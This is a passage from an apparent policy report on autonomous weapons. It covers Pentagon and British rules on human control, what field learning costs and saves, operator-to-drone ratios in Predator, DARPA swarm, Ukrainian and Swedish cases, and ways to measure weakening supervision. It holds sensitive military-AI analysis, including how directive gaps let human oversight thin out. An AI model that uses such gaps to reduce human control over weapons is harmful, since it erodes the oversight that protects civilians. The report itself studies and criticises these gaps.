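Monitoring rules also need staff to carry them out. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress. The office surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and officials from three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons, so the survey does not show that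 fielded weapons go unmonitored. But the division that manages training on the Pentagon's AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, and the department was unlikely to fill the rest.

### Fewer people under the same approval

Directive 3000.09 allows human involvement to fall considerably without a new senior review. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from that review even if software finds the targets, ranks them and times the shot, as long as an operator keeps control over which targets to engage. The directive sets no minimum time for the decision and no maximum number of weapons per operator. A weapon can therefore remain semi-autonomous under the directive even if its operator goes from studying each target for a minute to approving each one in five seconds.

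One approval can also cover several attacks. An operator may select a specific group, such as a particular tank formation, and leave the weapon to attack its members. Every tank of a certain model would not count as a specific group. Learning could make group approval more attractive, because a commander who trusts the weapon to recognise tanks has less reason to approve them one at a time.

Weapons that choose targets themselves can also be exempt if operators supervise them and use them to defend a base, ship or vehicle against incoming missiles, drones or other equipment. Operators must be able to stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. But the directive does not say how many weapons one person may supervise, and a unit could gradually lose the ability to intervene as that number rose. Inspectors checking compliance with the directive's rules on training and readable displays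 might find the problem if they tested operators at the new workload.

Commanders need senior approval to modify an exempt weapon so that it operates outside its exemption. Without that approval, they could not, for example, remove the operator's choice of target from a drone, even if its recognition model had improved. According to NDTV, the Pentagon wrote in the targeting doctrine it revised in April 2026 that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", but acknowledged that reliance on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas.

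British policy also permits control without continuous supervision. The United Kingdom has joined Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 binds it. Its 2022 defence AI policy also requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its operating limits beforehand. A British force could therefore remove an operator from a console and still comply with the policy if the limits provided enough control. If the weapon learns, the limits would provide enough control only if they continued to constrain what it had learned.

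### What governments say about self-learning

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. The text they agreed on in September 2026 is non-binding, so it does not ban weapons that learn or add a legal duty to review them.

Since 2021 the ICRC has called for a new treaty banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ban might not cover every weapon that learns. A drone that only learned to fly in wind could still have predictable effects, while one that changed how it identified targets might not. A weapon with a model that stayed fixed could also be banned if nobody understood how it chose targets.

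China has addressed self-learning more directly. In a 2018 paper for the talks, it listed five characteristics of the weapons that concerned it: they are lethal, operate without human control for the entire mission, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and evolve. By evolution, China meant that a weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond human expectations. In 2022 it used the same five to describe the weapons it considered unacceptable.

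If a weapon must have all five, the category is very narrow. A drone that learned to attack new kinds of target would fall outside it as long as an operator could still switch the drone off. The standard for evolution also depends on what people expected, so a government that designed a weapon to learn could say it had expected the result.

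## When is learning in the field worth its cost?

Each retrained version needs tests and legal reviews, which cost money that an armed force could spend on more machines or operators. Field learning is therefore worth its cost only if it saves more than it takes to run. The public figures cover only some of these costs and savings, and many come from companies that benefit when their equipment looks cheap.

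### The computer on board

A guidance module from The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, costs $300 per drone, according to Steckler (2026) in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*. Auterion (2025), which makes drone software, announced a $50 million Pentagon contract for 33,000 kits that let hand-flown drones track and hit moving targets. That is about $1,500 per kit, although the contract may also cover other work.

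The Fourth Law's own figures for its TFL-1 module are hard to reconcile. Its chief executive said in 2025 that the module added roughly 10% to a drone's cost and made strikes two to four times as effective, according to DroneXL (2026). A drone with the module sold for 18,500 hryvnias, which DroneXL converts to $448 and Ukrainska Pravda's *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (2025) to $382. If the module adds 10%, it accounts for about $40 of that price, not $300. The $300 figure may be for another version, since Militarnyi's *Ukraine’s Interceptor Drones Receive Modules That Automatically Target Shahed Drones* lists that price for a module made for interceptors, or about $800 with a camera. Defence Matters notes that no independent tests of the claimed gain in effectiveness have been published.

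These prices are for autonomy without learning. With the TFL-1, an operator picks the target and the module steers the final approach, which a model can do without learning in the field. Learning on the drone would need more computing power, and small computers already limit performance. Steckler reports that the best detection models for such hardware do about 30% worse than their laboratory versions.

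Scaleout's drone ran a small recognition model on a cheap computer that hobbyists can buy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*. In a separate demonstration for the Swedish Air Force, engineers cut the link to a computer in a laboratory. The computer continued "active learning" and sent its stored detections and model updates once the link returned. Active learning usually means choosing which images are most worth labelling, so a person may still have to label them.

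### Data, links and staff

An armed force may have many recordings but little data it can use for training. In 2024, according to Steckler, the manager of Project Linchpin, a US Army programme for AI software, said the Army's data was in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabelled.

Labelling drone footage takes a lot of work. Hale (2026) reports in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that the company Enabled Intelligence plans to train drone models on 500,000 hours of video. If analysts labelled just one frame per minute and spent ten seconds on each, they would need about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for about 40 people. Software could do some of the labelling, but people would have to check its labels.

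Links cost money too, and they give the enemy something to attack. GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* says that the most sophisticated models will probably have to run on computers elsewhere, over a link that can fail, while models small enough to run on the drone can do less. According to Steckler, China is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt an enemy's data, so a force that learns from the battlefield must also pay people to check the data it collects.

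Software and staff to manage the models may cost far more than the onboard computers. The US Navy uses underwater drones to find mines, and it pays Domino Data Lab for a system that retrains and monitors the drones' recognition models. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reported the $16.5 million award, and Tom's Hardware's *US Navy signs deal with AI firm for training underwater drones* reported a further deal in 2026 worth $99.7 million. The second sum would buy more than 330,000 guidance modules at $300 each. Calculating a cost per update would require knowing how many updates each award covers.

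### The price of testing

Nobody appears to have published the cost of testing a single update to a weapon that learns. The nearest figures, which Steckler cites from the research organisation RAND, put testing and evaluation at 21% of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15% for guided weapons. In 2012 the US Navy awarded a $262 million contract to develop the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter. If testing took 21% of that, it would cost about $55 million. The helicopter first flew in 2013, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019.

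An update should cost less to test than a new aircraft, but testers have to check more than the problem engineers meant to fix. Steckler describes a "seesaw effect" in which self-driving cars trained on crash data began to swerve so violently that they crashed more often.

In Ukraine, private companies pay for a drone's early versions and the military tests working prototypes, according to *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Military test budgets there therefore understate the cost of getting a new system working.

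### What learning can save

The most obvious saving is in operators. The US Air Force spends about $65,000 to put each drone pilot through undergraduate training, according to the Government Accountability Office, as quoted by a user in *Costs of training USAF pilots*, a thread on an online forum for military pilots. The estimate came from the Air Force's training command and excludes later training on a particular aircraft. A course run by the maker of the Predator drone takes 36 hours of flying, 59 in a simulator and 114 of study, according to a company release quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine. A force saves the training cost once for each pilot it does without, and that pilot's pay every year.

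In a long war, money is a poor measure of an operator's worth. *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a week, and that frontline units have only 50 to 60% of the troops they should have. A unit that short of troops cannot replace an operator by spending another $65,000.

Learning may also prevent the loss of machines and avoid some repairs. DARPA argues that this matters because American military equipment stays in service for a long time. Missions change over a vehicle's life, custom fixes are uncommon, and a skilled technician has to install them. A controller that adapts by itself could keep a damaged or modified vehicle useful during the months or years it can take to procure a fix.

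### The break-even condition

Over a year, learning pays for itself if:

S + L > F + N × V

Here S is the yearly saving on operators and L is the value of the losses avoided. F is the fixed cost of computers, links, data work and staff. N is the number of updates in the year, and V is the cost of validating one.

Suppose an army has a hundred supply vehicles that learn in the field. All the numbers here are invented. Learning lets the army cut 30 operator posts that cost $100,000 a year each and prevents the loss of five vehicles worth $200,000 each, for a total saving of $4 million. The fixed cost is $1.5 million, and each validation costs $0.3 million.

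| Updates per year | Savings ($ million) | Total cost ($ million) | Net result ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 | 3.3 | +0.7 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 3.9 | +0.1 |
| 9 | 4.0 | 4.2 | −0.2 |
| 12 | 4.0 | 5.1 | −1.1 |

The table assumes that 12 updates save the same $4 million as six. Twelve would probably save more, but validating the additional six costs $1.8 million, so they are worth making only if they raise total savings above $5.8 million.

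Most of the benefit depends on cutting the posts. If the army kept all 30 operators for difficult cases, the savings would fall to $1 million, less than the fixed cost. An army that has justified a learning system by its savings therefore has a financial reason to cut operators even where they are still useful as a reserve.

N includes only the versions that somebody must validate. A controller may adjust itself thousands of times in a mission, but those adjustments add nothing to N if certifiers have approved its method and limits. Most of the cost then comes before the vehicle enters service.

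### Compared with frequent central retraining

A learning system can pass this test and still not be worth buying, because the army could instead release updates centrally every few months. Central updates need less equipment at each unit and produce fewer versions to check.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that central retraining achieves 90% of the savings, or $3.6 million. Its fixed cost is $1 million and its four validations cost $0.3 million each, for a total of $2.2 million. The army saves a net $1.4 million, twice as much as with six updates a year in the first example. The faster system would save $0.4 million more but cost $1.1 million more.

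Retraining with a separate release step can also be quick. In *What the Navy AI and Data Strategy Asks of Defense Programs*, Domino Data Lab claims that its work on mine-hunting drones cut retraining from 12 months to six days, and the time to put a model on a vehicle from six months to six days. In *DoD using AI, machine learning to speed up improvements to uncrewed vehicles*, Taylor (2024) reports a Pentagon official's similar account of the old process, in which operators took the software out of an underwater drone and mailed it to engineers, who returned it six months later. The official said software improvements now take a few days. The US Navy has also shown that it can update combat software on ships during a deployment, according to Schmidt and Guertin (2025) in *The Pentagon’s Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*.

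If Domino's two steps run one after the other, a new model takes 12 days to arrive. Whether that is fast enough depends on how often the enemy changes its mines. If a new mine stayed in use for a year, the drones would be out of date for about 3% of that time. If the enemy changed its mines every two weeks, each model would be useful for only two days. Learning at the unit or on the drone would then be much easier to justify, but only if the checks were also fast.

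A vehicle that has just lost its grip on a muddy slope has to adjust its own controls or get help from an operator. Central retraining cannot help with such immediate problems.

### One-way drones, ground vehicles and combat aircraft

A cheap one-way drone gains little from learning on board, because it will never fly a second mission. Its recordings can still improve later drones through a central release, and validating that release is affordable when it covers many drones. A $300,000 validation adds $6 per drone across 50,000 drones, but $300 per drone across 1,000. According to Steckler, Ukraine uses about 9,000 drones a day, so it would use 50,000 in less than a week.

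Learning also has to improve on what a frozen model does. Steckler cites a 2025 CSIS report that found AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, although their precision remained low. Suppose a drone costs $400 and 15% arrive, so each arrival costs about $2,670. A $300 module that raises the share to 75% cuts this to about $930. If retraining then raised the share to 80%, the cost would fall only to $875. The drone would still need a pilot, so retraining would save drones but not operators. Onboard computing adds proportionally less to the price of a more expensive munition. The Russian Lancet costs $30,000 to $35,000, according to *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, so a $1,500 kit would add at most 5%.

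Learning in the field is probably most worthwhile for a reusable ground vehicle. It comes back with its recordings, it can use a lesson on hundreds of later missions, and driving it takes many hours of an operator's time. How much of that time is saved depends on which work the vehicle learns to do. The Cipher Brief describes armed Ukrainian robots that held frontline positions for 45 days in late 2025. People controlled them remotely and reloaded them every 48 hours. A robot that learned to drive itself would need less remote control but just as much reloading.

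Preventing a single combat aircraft crash could pay for years of work, but each validation is expensive. Suppose an aircraft costs $50 million and a learning controller prevents one loss every five years, saving $10 million a year. If we assume a fixed cost of $3 million a year and $5 million per validation, releasing one new version a year saves a net $2 million, while releasing two loses $3 million. The best choice may be a controller that adapts to damage within approved limits and receives all other changes through rare central releases. Steckler similarly thinks that advanced fighters probably warrant years of evaluation, while developers can test cheap drones in the field and update them quickly.

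### Thinner validation in war

An armed force at war can make frequent updates practical by testing them less. Steckler reports that Ukraine has cut its approval time for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. A soldier told him that if a system fails at the front, "we simply stop using it". Steckler argues that in a war for survival, fielding a system too late can be as deadly as fielding it too early.

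In the supply vehicle example, suppose the army spends $50,000 on each validation instead of $300,000. Twelve updates then leave a surplus of $1.9 million instead of a loss of $1.1 million. But if one bad version a year passes validation and destroys 15 vehicles, that costs $3 million, and the army is back to losing $1.1 million.

Less testing lowers the cost of an update but doesn't make it more reliable. If testers run 30 trials without a failure, they can rule out only failure rates above about 10%, whereas 300 such trials would rule out rates above about 1%. Steckler cites the American Switchblade drones, which underperformed in Ukraine because limited early testing had left them unprepared for jamming. He expects a major war to lower most of the barriers to military AI, but not all the technical ones.

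The United States has loosened its checks without facing such a threat to its survival. A Pentagon board can now waive testing requirements not set by law, according to War on the Rocks, which warns that the department's ability to evaluate AI has not kept up. In May 2025 the Pentagon also ordered a nearly 74% staff cut at its operational test office. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the Pentagon's first AI chief, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that the department "is not well postured yet" to test software that needs continuous updates.

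The soldier's remedy works when drones keep crashing, but not when a new version attacks farm lorries and the crew never find out. The break-even condition also excludes the deaths of the people in those lorries, unless the armed force decides to count them.

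## What has happened to operators where autonomy is already in use?

Learning can save an armed force money on operators only if the force needs fewer of them. The US Air Force has been trying to have each pilot control more aircraft since the mid-2000s. Researchers have since put one person in charge of about a hundred robots, and Russia and Ukraine have fitted drones with guidance software during their war. The operator's work changed in all of these cases, for different reasons, but learning in the field was rarely one of them.

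### Four Predators and one pilot

Two people at a ground station operated the MQ-1 Predator, an American surveillance and strike drone. A pilot flew it and a sensor operator ran its cameras. In the mid-2000s the Air Force tested Multi-Aircraft Control, which had one pilot control four Predators. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Predators fly first four-ship sorties*, the pilot could engage a target with one aircraft while the other three flew nearby on standby. Each aircraft still had its own sensor operator.

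Four Predators flown separately need eight people at the controls, and under the new system they needed five. The number of pilots fell by 75%, from four to one, but the whole crew shrank by only 38% because each aircraft still needed someone to watch its sensor feed.

The system became operational in March 2006 and flew over Iraq (Dumboski, 2006, *Nellis unit incorporates newest Predator control system*). Yet SatNews' *Multiple “Flying Remotely By The Seat Of Their Fatigue Pants” Is U.S.A.F* (2009) reported that in May 2009 each crew was still flying one Predator from one ground station, and that the Air Force's chief of staff was asking for pilots to fly several at once. Ten years later, a director at General Atomics, which makes the Predator, told the defence publication Janes that a multi-aircraft system the company had developed several years earlier "was not adopted". These accounts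 can all be true if the Air Force used the system in a few units but never made it standard.

The design works only while no more than one aircraft needs its pilot. Suppose each of the four needs the pilot's full attention 10% of the time, at random. Two or more will then need it at once about 5% of the time. If the fighting intensifies and each needs the pilot 30% of the time, that rises to about 35%. The later system that General Atomics described to Janes lets one pilot control several MQ-9s, the Predator's larger successor, during transit flights and routine surveillance, which are the quieter parts of the job.

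CSIS's *Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force* found that remotely piloted surveillance aircraft had lower personnel costs than crewed ones, both per aircraft and per hour flown. But commanders wanted so many flights that total personnel did not fall. At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, a speaker recalled an Air Force plan for 50 "combat lines" (roughly, patrols it could keep going at once) by 2011 and 65 by 2013. That growth would cancel out a 23% cut in the crew behind each line.

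The Air Force had too few pilots and sensor operators to meet its own staffing targets, according to *Unmanned Aerial Systems*, a report by the Government Accountability Office. The Air Force wanted enough of them by 2024 to give crews breaks from combat operations, but did not track its progress.

Pilots and sensor operators are also only part of the workforce. Clausen writes in *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial combat air patrol capabilities* that airmen from more than 30 career fields maintain or operate the Predators and Reapers (MQ-9s). A count of pilots per aircraft omits nearly all of those fields.

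None of this history depended on field learning. Control software, the demand for patrols and the supply of pilots are enough to explain it.

### One commander and about a hundred robots

*GURU* (2026), a paper on AI systems for engineering and operations, reports that in 2019 DARPA still described at least one operator per vehicle as normal for military drones. In DARPA's CODE programme, one mission commander had already supervised several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications or GPS.

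Another DARPA programme, OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), aimed to use teams of up to 250 drones and ground robots in mock towns. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, measured the workload of two people who took turns commanding an OFFSET swarm at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

The commander wore a virtual reality headset and looked down on a three-dimensional model of the town. To search a building, the commander picked a "surveil" tactic and pointed at it. Software then chose suitable robots nearby, and each robot planned its own route. Engineers had written much of the mission plan beforehand, so the commander could launch dozens of robots with one instruction. According to Oregon State University, Adams compared the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments.

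On the main days of the exercise, the swarm had roughly 80 to 90 real robots and at least 30 simulated ones. A commander who spent five seconds on each of 90 robots would need seven and a half minutes. The drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, so the commander mostly had to deal with the robots in groups.

Software estimated the commander's workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100, using heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. A score of 60 or more counted as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (about 3%) reached that level, equivalent to about half an hour of overload in 17 hours. Overload occurred in eight of the twelve shifts.

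The overload came in clusters. On 16 November visitors were watching, and the team wanted as many robots moving as possible. In the first 35 minutes, 16% of the estimates indicated overload, against about 5% in the rest of the shift. Robots blocked one another's paths over the launch area, and the commander stepped in sooner than usual to free them. The longest unbroken overload of that shift lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds. It came after most of the visitors had left, as the commander tried to work out which robots were still active.

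The next day, gusts reached 28 miles an hour and the radio network kept failing, so hardly anything flew for much of the shift. When the commander sent up two drones as a test, the display failed to show the tactic, and fixing the problem pushed the commander's estimated workload into overload. A commander who can cope with 90 working robots can apparently still struggle with two when something goes wrong.

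Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with a "Yes!", and the commanders did complete their work in the missions, which supports that answer. But both commanders had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week. The researchers estimated visual workload with a model built for another task because the headset left no room for an eye tracker, even though one commander rated vision as the largest part of the job. Some of the estimates were probably too high, however, because stress raises the heart rate.

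The robots also had an easy recognition task, because DARPA used printed tags, like large barcodes, to stand for enemies, civilians, bombs and intelligence. The commander never had to judge whether a shape under some trees was a gun, and would have needed more time for each decision with real targets.

The person running the swarm had help from other team members, who watched for safety hazards, ran the software that passed on commands and changed batteries. If 80 drones flew constantly on 15-minute batteries, they would need 320 battery changes an hour. At a minute each, that would be work for more than five people.

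*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a second OFFSET system, RISE, which its developers used to test whether a single operator could command more than 150 vehicles. They redesigned its software and displays using lessons from the early exercises, which is ordinary engineering. In the swarm that Adams and colleagues studied, prepared tactics, automatic assignment and route planning allowed the commander to direct many vehicles. The robots did not need to learn from one mission to the next.

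### The last 500 metres in Ukraine

In June 2025 neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). Software could lock on to a target or help a drone navigate, but people still had to identify the target and retrain the model for unfamiliar areas.

The software was also unreliable. In footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer that had tested machine vision for almost two years called it "raw". The cameras on its small piloted drones could not recognise a target from 500 metres away, and the drones had trouble following moving targets.

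By September 2026 Russia and Ukraine were both using drones that could steer themselves through the final approach. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons expert at the University of Notre Dame, describes a typical case in Salon. In November 2025 a Ukrainian pilot selected what was probably a Russian tank. When the radio link failed, the drone guided itself the rest of the way. One Ukrainian module takes over for the last 500 metres. McAuliffe says there are no reliable counts, but that such drones seem to be a small percentage of the millions both countries have deployed.

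The pilot's job has changed less than this might suggest. If a drone flies 500 metres of a ten-kilometre route by itself, a person still has to fly the other 95%. At 100 kilometres an hour, the autonomous part lasts 18 seconds.

The larger saving in pilots' time comes from hitting targets more often. If each flight takes 20 minutes of a pilot's time and 15% of flights hit their target, one hit takes 133 minutes of piloting on average. If final guidance raises the hit rate to 45%, one hit takes 44 minutes. Each drone still needs as many pilots as before, but the force needs a third as much piloting for the same number of hits. It could use the time saved to rest its pilots, although the American experience with surveillance patrols suggests that it would fly more missions.

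Both armies took the pilot out of the final seconds of some attacks because jamming cuts the link between pilot and drone. They also used another solution. From 2024 Russia made heavy use of drones that unreel a fibre-optic cable behind them, and Ukraine raced to catch up. Radio jamming does not affect the cable, so the pilot stays in control until impact. Both armies turned to cable partly because machine vision was not ready.

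A few systems go further than final guidance. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukraine had struck targets in occupied Crimea with a drone that chose them itself and had no radio link to a pilot, but that Ukraine had not mass-produced it. In the same month, a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. According to McAuliffe, people had selected the petrol station, and the software picked the exact point to hit. More human control over the aim point would not have saved anyone there, because people had chosen the station.

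One operator can also direct several attack drones, at least on a test range. On 13 January 2026, one operator in Florida used Auterion's software to send three armed drones against three separate targets at the same time, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*. The account comes from Auterion. A test with three drones on a friendly range shows little about how many a crew could manage under fire, where jamming may cause all of them to need help at once.

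### How sure are analysts about the V2U?

The Russian V2U is the best-known drone that may find and attack targets in combat without an operator. Much of what analysts know about it comes from wreckage. McAuliffe reports that Ukrainian specialists found a small Nvidia computer designed to run AI software, and that V2Us recovered in late 2025 no longer had the external communications equipment that would suggest operator control.

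If those examples had no radio, it is fairly safe to conclude that nobody could have called them off after launch. The computer suggests that the drone could pick a target, but it doesn't show how Russian crews use the drone. They might load an image of one particular building, or give the drone an area and a list of vehicle types, and the wreckage could look much the same. Wreckage also can't show how often the drone picks the right thing. McAuliffe writes only that the V2U's systems are "configured to enable" autonomous selection.

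In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War described a Russian drone with similar equipment but did not name it. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day, in test groups of two to six, and the drone could reportedly strike without human approval. This may be the same weapon, so the two accounts should not count as independent evidence.

The V2U can do little to help train later drones. It has no radio to transmit its video, so its developers would have to rely on footage from other drones, including piloted ones. In general, one-way drones that depend less on an operator also provide their makers with less information about how they performed.

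### Losses, shortages and remote control

The danger to soldiers and the shortage of them give Ukraine a stronger motive than jamming for wanting fewer people near the front. Since 2024 an elite Russian unit called Rubicon has hunted drone crews along with their vehicles, antennas and launch sites, according to The Cipher Brief. Evacuating a wounded soldier takes one to three days. Fedorov disclosed that 200,000 troops were absent without leave and that two million men of military age were avoiding mobilisation. Some frontline units have only 30% of the people they should have.

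Fedorov's stated aim was to "remove UAV operators from the battlefield". In the near term, this meant letting them control drones from anywhere in the country, with full autonomy as the eventual goal. Moving operators to safety doesn't change how many drones each one flies, but it can still ease the shortage. A brigade with 100 operators that loses 10% of them a month has to train 120 replacements a year. If its operators work from the rear and it loses 1% a month, it has to train 12. But long-distance control depends on a link that the enemy can attack, which is a reason to still want autonomy.

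Troop shortages also affect how carefully people check software's output. The Cipher Brief reports that Avengers, the Ukrainian system that finds targets in drone video, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. People validate the results. Checking that many would take five people a full week at one minute each, or 50 people at ten minutes each. An army short of troops will find it much easier to spare five people than 50, so the checks may be very brief.

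Ukraine appears ready to stop requiring a person to approve each attack on one kind of target, incoming drones. The Octopus interceptor can detect and destroy them without that approval, as some air defence systems have done for decades. This seems to conflict with Ukrainian defence ministry rules, which McAuliffe says require people to verify targets in the "final stages of interception". The ministry may make an exception for defence against drones, or crews may not use the Octopus's full autonomy.

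### The Swedish test

In January 2026 a small drone flew over a test range in Karlskoga, Sweden, found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The drone was part of a BAE Systems Bofors programme for cheap loitering munitions, and Scaleout supplied the AI. The search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320, according to Tom's Hardware.

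In the test described in TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, no one took the controls, but people set the mission's parameters and pressed a button to start it. They also kept a pilot on standby and a live connection to the drone throughout, though the drone did not need the connection to complete its task. The test still used at least one person for one drone, which is no better than the ratio for a drone that a pilot flies by hand.

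A single flight is also very little evidence, and an armed force could not dismiss the standby pilot on the strength of it.

Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) explains how such a drone chooses a target. The article covers a strike demonstration at Karlskoga that Tom's Hardware treats as a separate flight with a different airframe. A recognition model finds vehicles in the video, software estimates each one's position, and a weighted formula scores them. The drone goes after the vehicle with the highest score. If it loses sight of that vehicle, it flies to the last known position and looks again.

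People decide beforehand what the formula should value, but they may not foresee which target the drone will attack. In an invented example, the score is a vehicle's importance multiplied by the model's confidence that it has identified the vehicle correctly. A missile launcher worth 10 points, identified with 60% confidence, scores 6. A command vehicle worth 7 points, identified with 90% confidence, scores 6.3, so the drone attacks it, even though the people who set the weights considered the launcher more important.

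The drone updates its list of targets throughout the flight, but the next flight would start with the same recognition model and the same formula, so this doesn't count as learning here. According to Scaleout, a separate system retrains the models and sends new versions to the drones. Scaleout's marketing piece *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* refers to enabling drones "to learn and operate" in the Arctic, but the engineering article supports only the claim that they can operate there.

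Weapons that choose a target without an operator also predate the Swedish drone. According to TechRadar, Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radars whose positions nobody knew at launch. The Swedish drone does something similar with a camera, which is harder because a radar's own transmissions reveal its position.

### How much of the change came from learning?

The table shows who did what in each case. "Before" means the usual way of operating such a machine, because not every case had a measured baseline.

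| Case | Operators before | Operators after | People per machine | Field learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator with Multi-Aircraft Control | A pilot flew each aircraft | One pilot handled four | From 2 to 1.25 at the controls | None |
| OFFSET swarm | At least one operator directed each vehicle | A commander chose tactics for groups | One commander for 80 to 90 real robots, plus support staff | No sign of any |
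| Drones with final guidance in Ukraine | A pilot steered to impact | A pilot picks the target and flies most of the way | Little changed per flight | Possible, through retrained models |
| Russian V2U | An operator picked the target and steered | A crew launches it, and software reportedly does the rest | Unknown | Unknown |
| Swedish test | An operator picked the target and steered | People set limits, started the mission and stood by | At least one for one drone | None in flight |

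Operators' work with the Predators, the OFFSET swarm and the Swedish drone would almost certainly have changed in the same way even if none of these systems had learned after entering service. The same is probably true of the V2U, because a model trained in advance could do everything that analysts attribute to it.

Final guidance in Ukraine is harder to judge. The model on a given drone may be frozen, but engineers may have trained it on footage from thousands of earlier flights before releasing it centrally, which counts as field learning. The timing suggests that something other than field learning changed the pilot's job. Russia began using drones with machine vision in the second half of 2023, and Ukraine demonstrated its own in March 2024, two years before it opened its store of combat footage to allies. This is not conclusive, because Ukrainian developers could have had their own footage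 by then. It seems more likely that jamming led both armies to put guidance on the drone, and that retraining later improved it.

If so, retraining may have reduced the number of flights, and therefore the amount of piloting, needed per hit. Showing this would require comparing the same drone's hit rates with an older and a newer model in the same conditions, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

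Retraining may also keep the need for operators from growing, an effect that crew sizes would not reveal. Scaleout accepts that a fixed recognition model gets worse as new camouflage and new kinds of target appear. If Ukrainian engineers stopped retraining their models, more drones would miss and pilots would have to fly more missions to compensate.

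## What evidence would show that learning is reducing reliance on people?

No armed force appears to have published a comparison between units whose machines learn in the field and similar units whose machines do not. A convincing test must measure each step from learning to weaker supervision and separate the effect of learning from the effects of other changes that happened at the same time.

### A measure for each link

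| Link | Measure | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Machines learn from use | Errors per hour, for the newest version and for the version from before any field learning | Both versions run on the same new test missions |
| Learning cuts interventions | Interventions per hour at equal mission difficulty | Mission logs |
| Fewer operators run each machine | Operators and support staff per machine, and their hours per mission | Duty rosters |
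| Supervision weakens | Share of decisions to use force that a person could have changed, and share of machine errors caught | Logs and planted errors |
| The change is hard to reverse | Success when people must take back control | Surprise takeovers in exercises |

Missions should be equally difficult when intervention rates are compared, because easier missions can lower the rate even if the drone has not improved. Suppose a drone needs one intervention an hour on easy missions and seven on hard ones. A unit that splits its flying time evenly between them averages four an hour. If it then flies only easy missions, the average falls to one. Testers should grade missions by terrain, weather and jamming before anyone flies them. If they wait until afterwards, they may be tempted to call a mission hard because the drone did badly.

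The staffing measure includes support staff because a unit that cuts its operators from ten to four but adds five image analysts and a technician still has ten people.

Investigators need more than a record of approvals to measure how many decisions a person could have changed. For example, an operator might approve all of 200 attacks, but the logs might show that the radio link was down at the critical moment in 20 of them, and that in another 60 the operator had less time than tests show a person needs. The operator could then have changed at most 120 of the decisions, or 60%. The true figure could be lower, since the operator also needed a clear view of the target and permission to refuse.

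To test how well a crew can take over from a drone's software, the people running an exercise can switch off the drone's autonomy without warning, then record how long the crew take to regain control and how often they finish safely. A harder test is to leave the autonomy off for a week and give the unit no extra staff. If the unit can no longer do its job, it has come to depend on the software.

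Evaluators need to watch the people as well as the machines. At the 2015 finals of a DARPA competition for disaster-response robots, evaluators observed 20 teams' operators in their control rooms and their robots on the course. *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Norton, Ober and colleagues, 2017) examined how the number of attempts, the time taken and the critical incidents varied with the way each team controlled its robot. But each team had chosen its own method, so a good score could reflect a better team instead of a better method, a problem that a trial of learning would have to avoid.

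### Why falling interventions prove little

The catch rate is the share of a machine's errors that its supervisors correct in time. If every intervention fixes a real error, then:

machine errors = interventions / catch rate

missed errors = machine errors − interventions

Suppose operators' interventions fall from four an hour to one, while the share of the machine's errors that they catch falls from 90% to 60%. The machine's errors fall from about 4.4 an hour (4 / 0.9) to about 1.7 (1 / 0.6), but the errors that nobody corrects rise from about 0.44 an hour to 0.67.

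The same fall in interventions fits very different situations:

| Situation | Machine errors per hour | Catch rate | Interventions per hour | Missed errors per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4.4 | 90% | 4 | 0.44 |
| Better machine, equally alert operator | 1.1 | 90% | 1 | 0.11 |
| Better machine, less alert operator | 1.7 | 60% | 1 | 0.67 |
| Same machine, inattentive operator | 4.4 | 22.5% | 1 | 3.44 |

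An armed force that tracked only interventions would see a 75% improvement in all three cases. At one intervention an hour, missed errors rise if the catch rate falls below about 69%.

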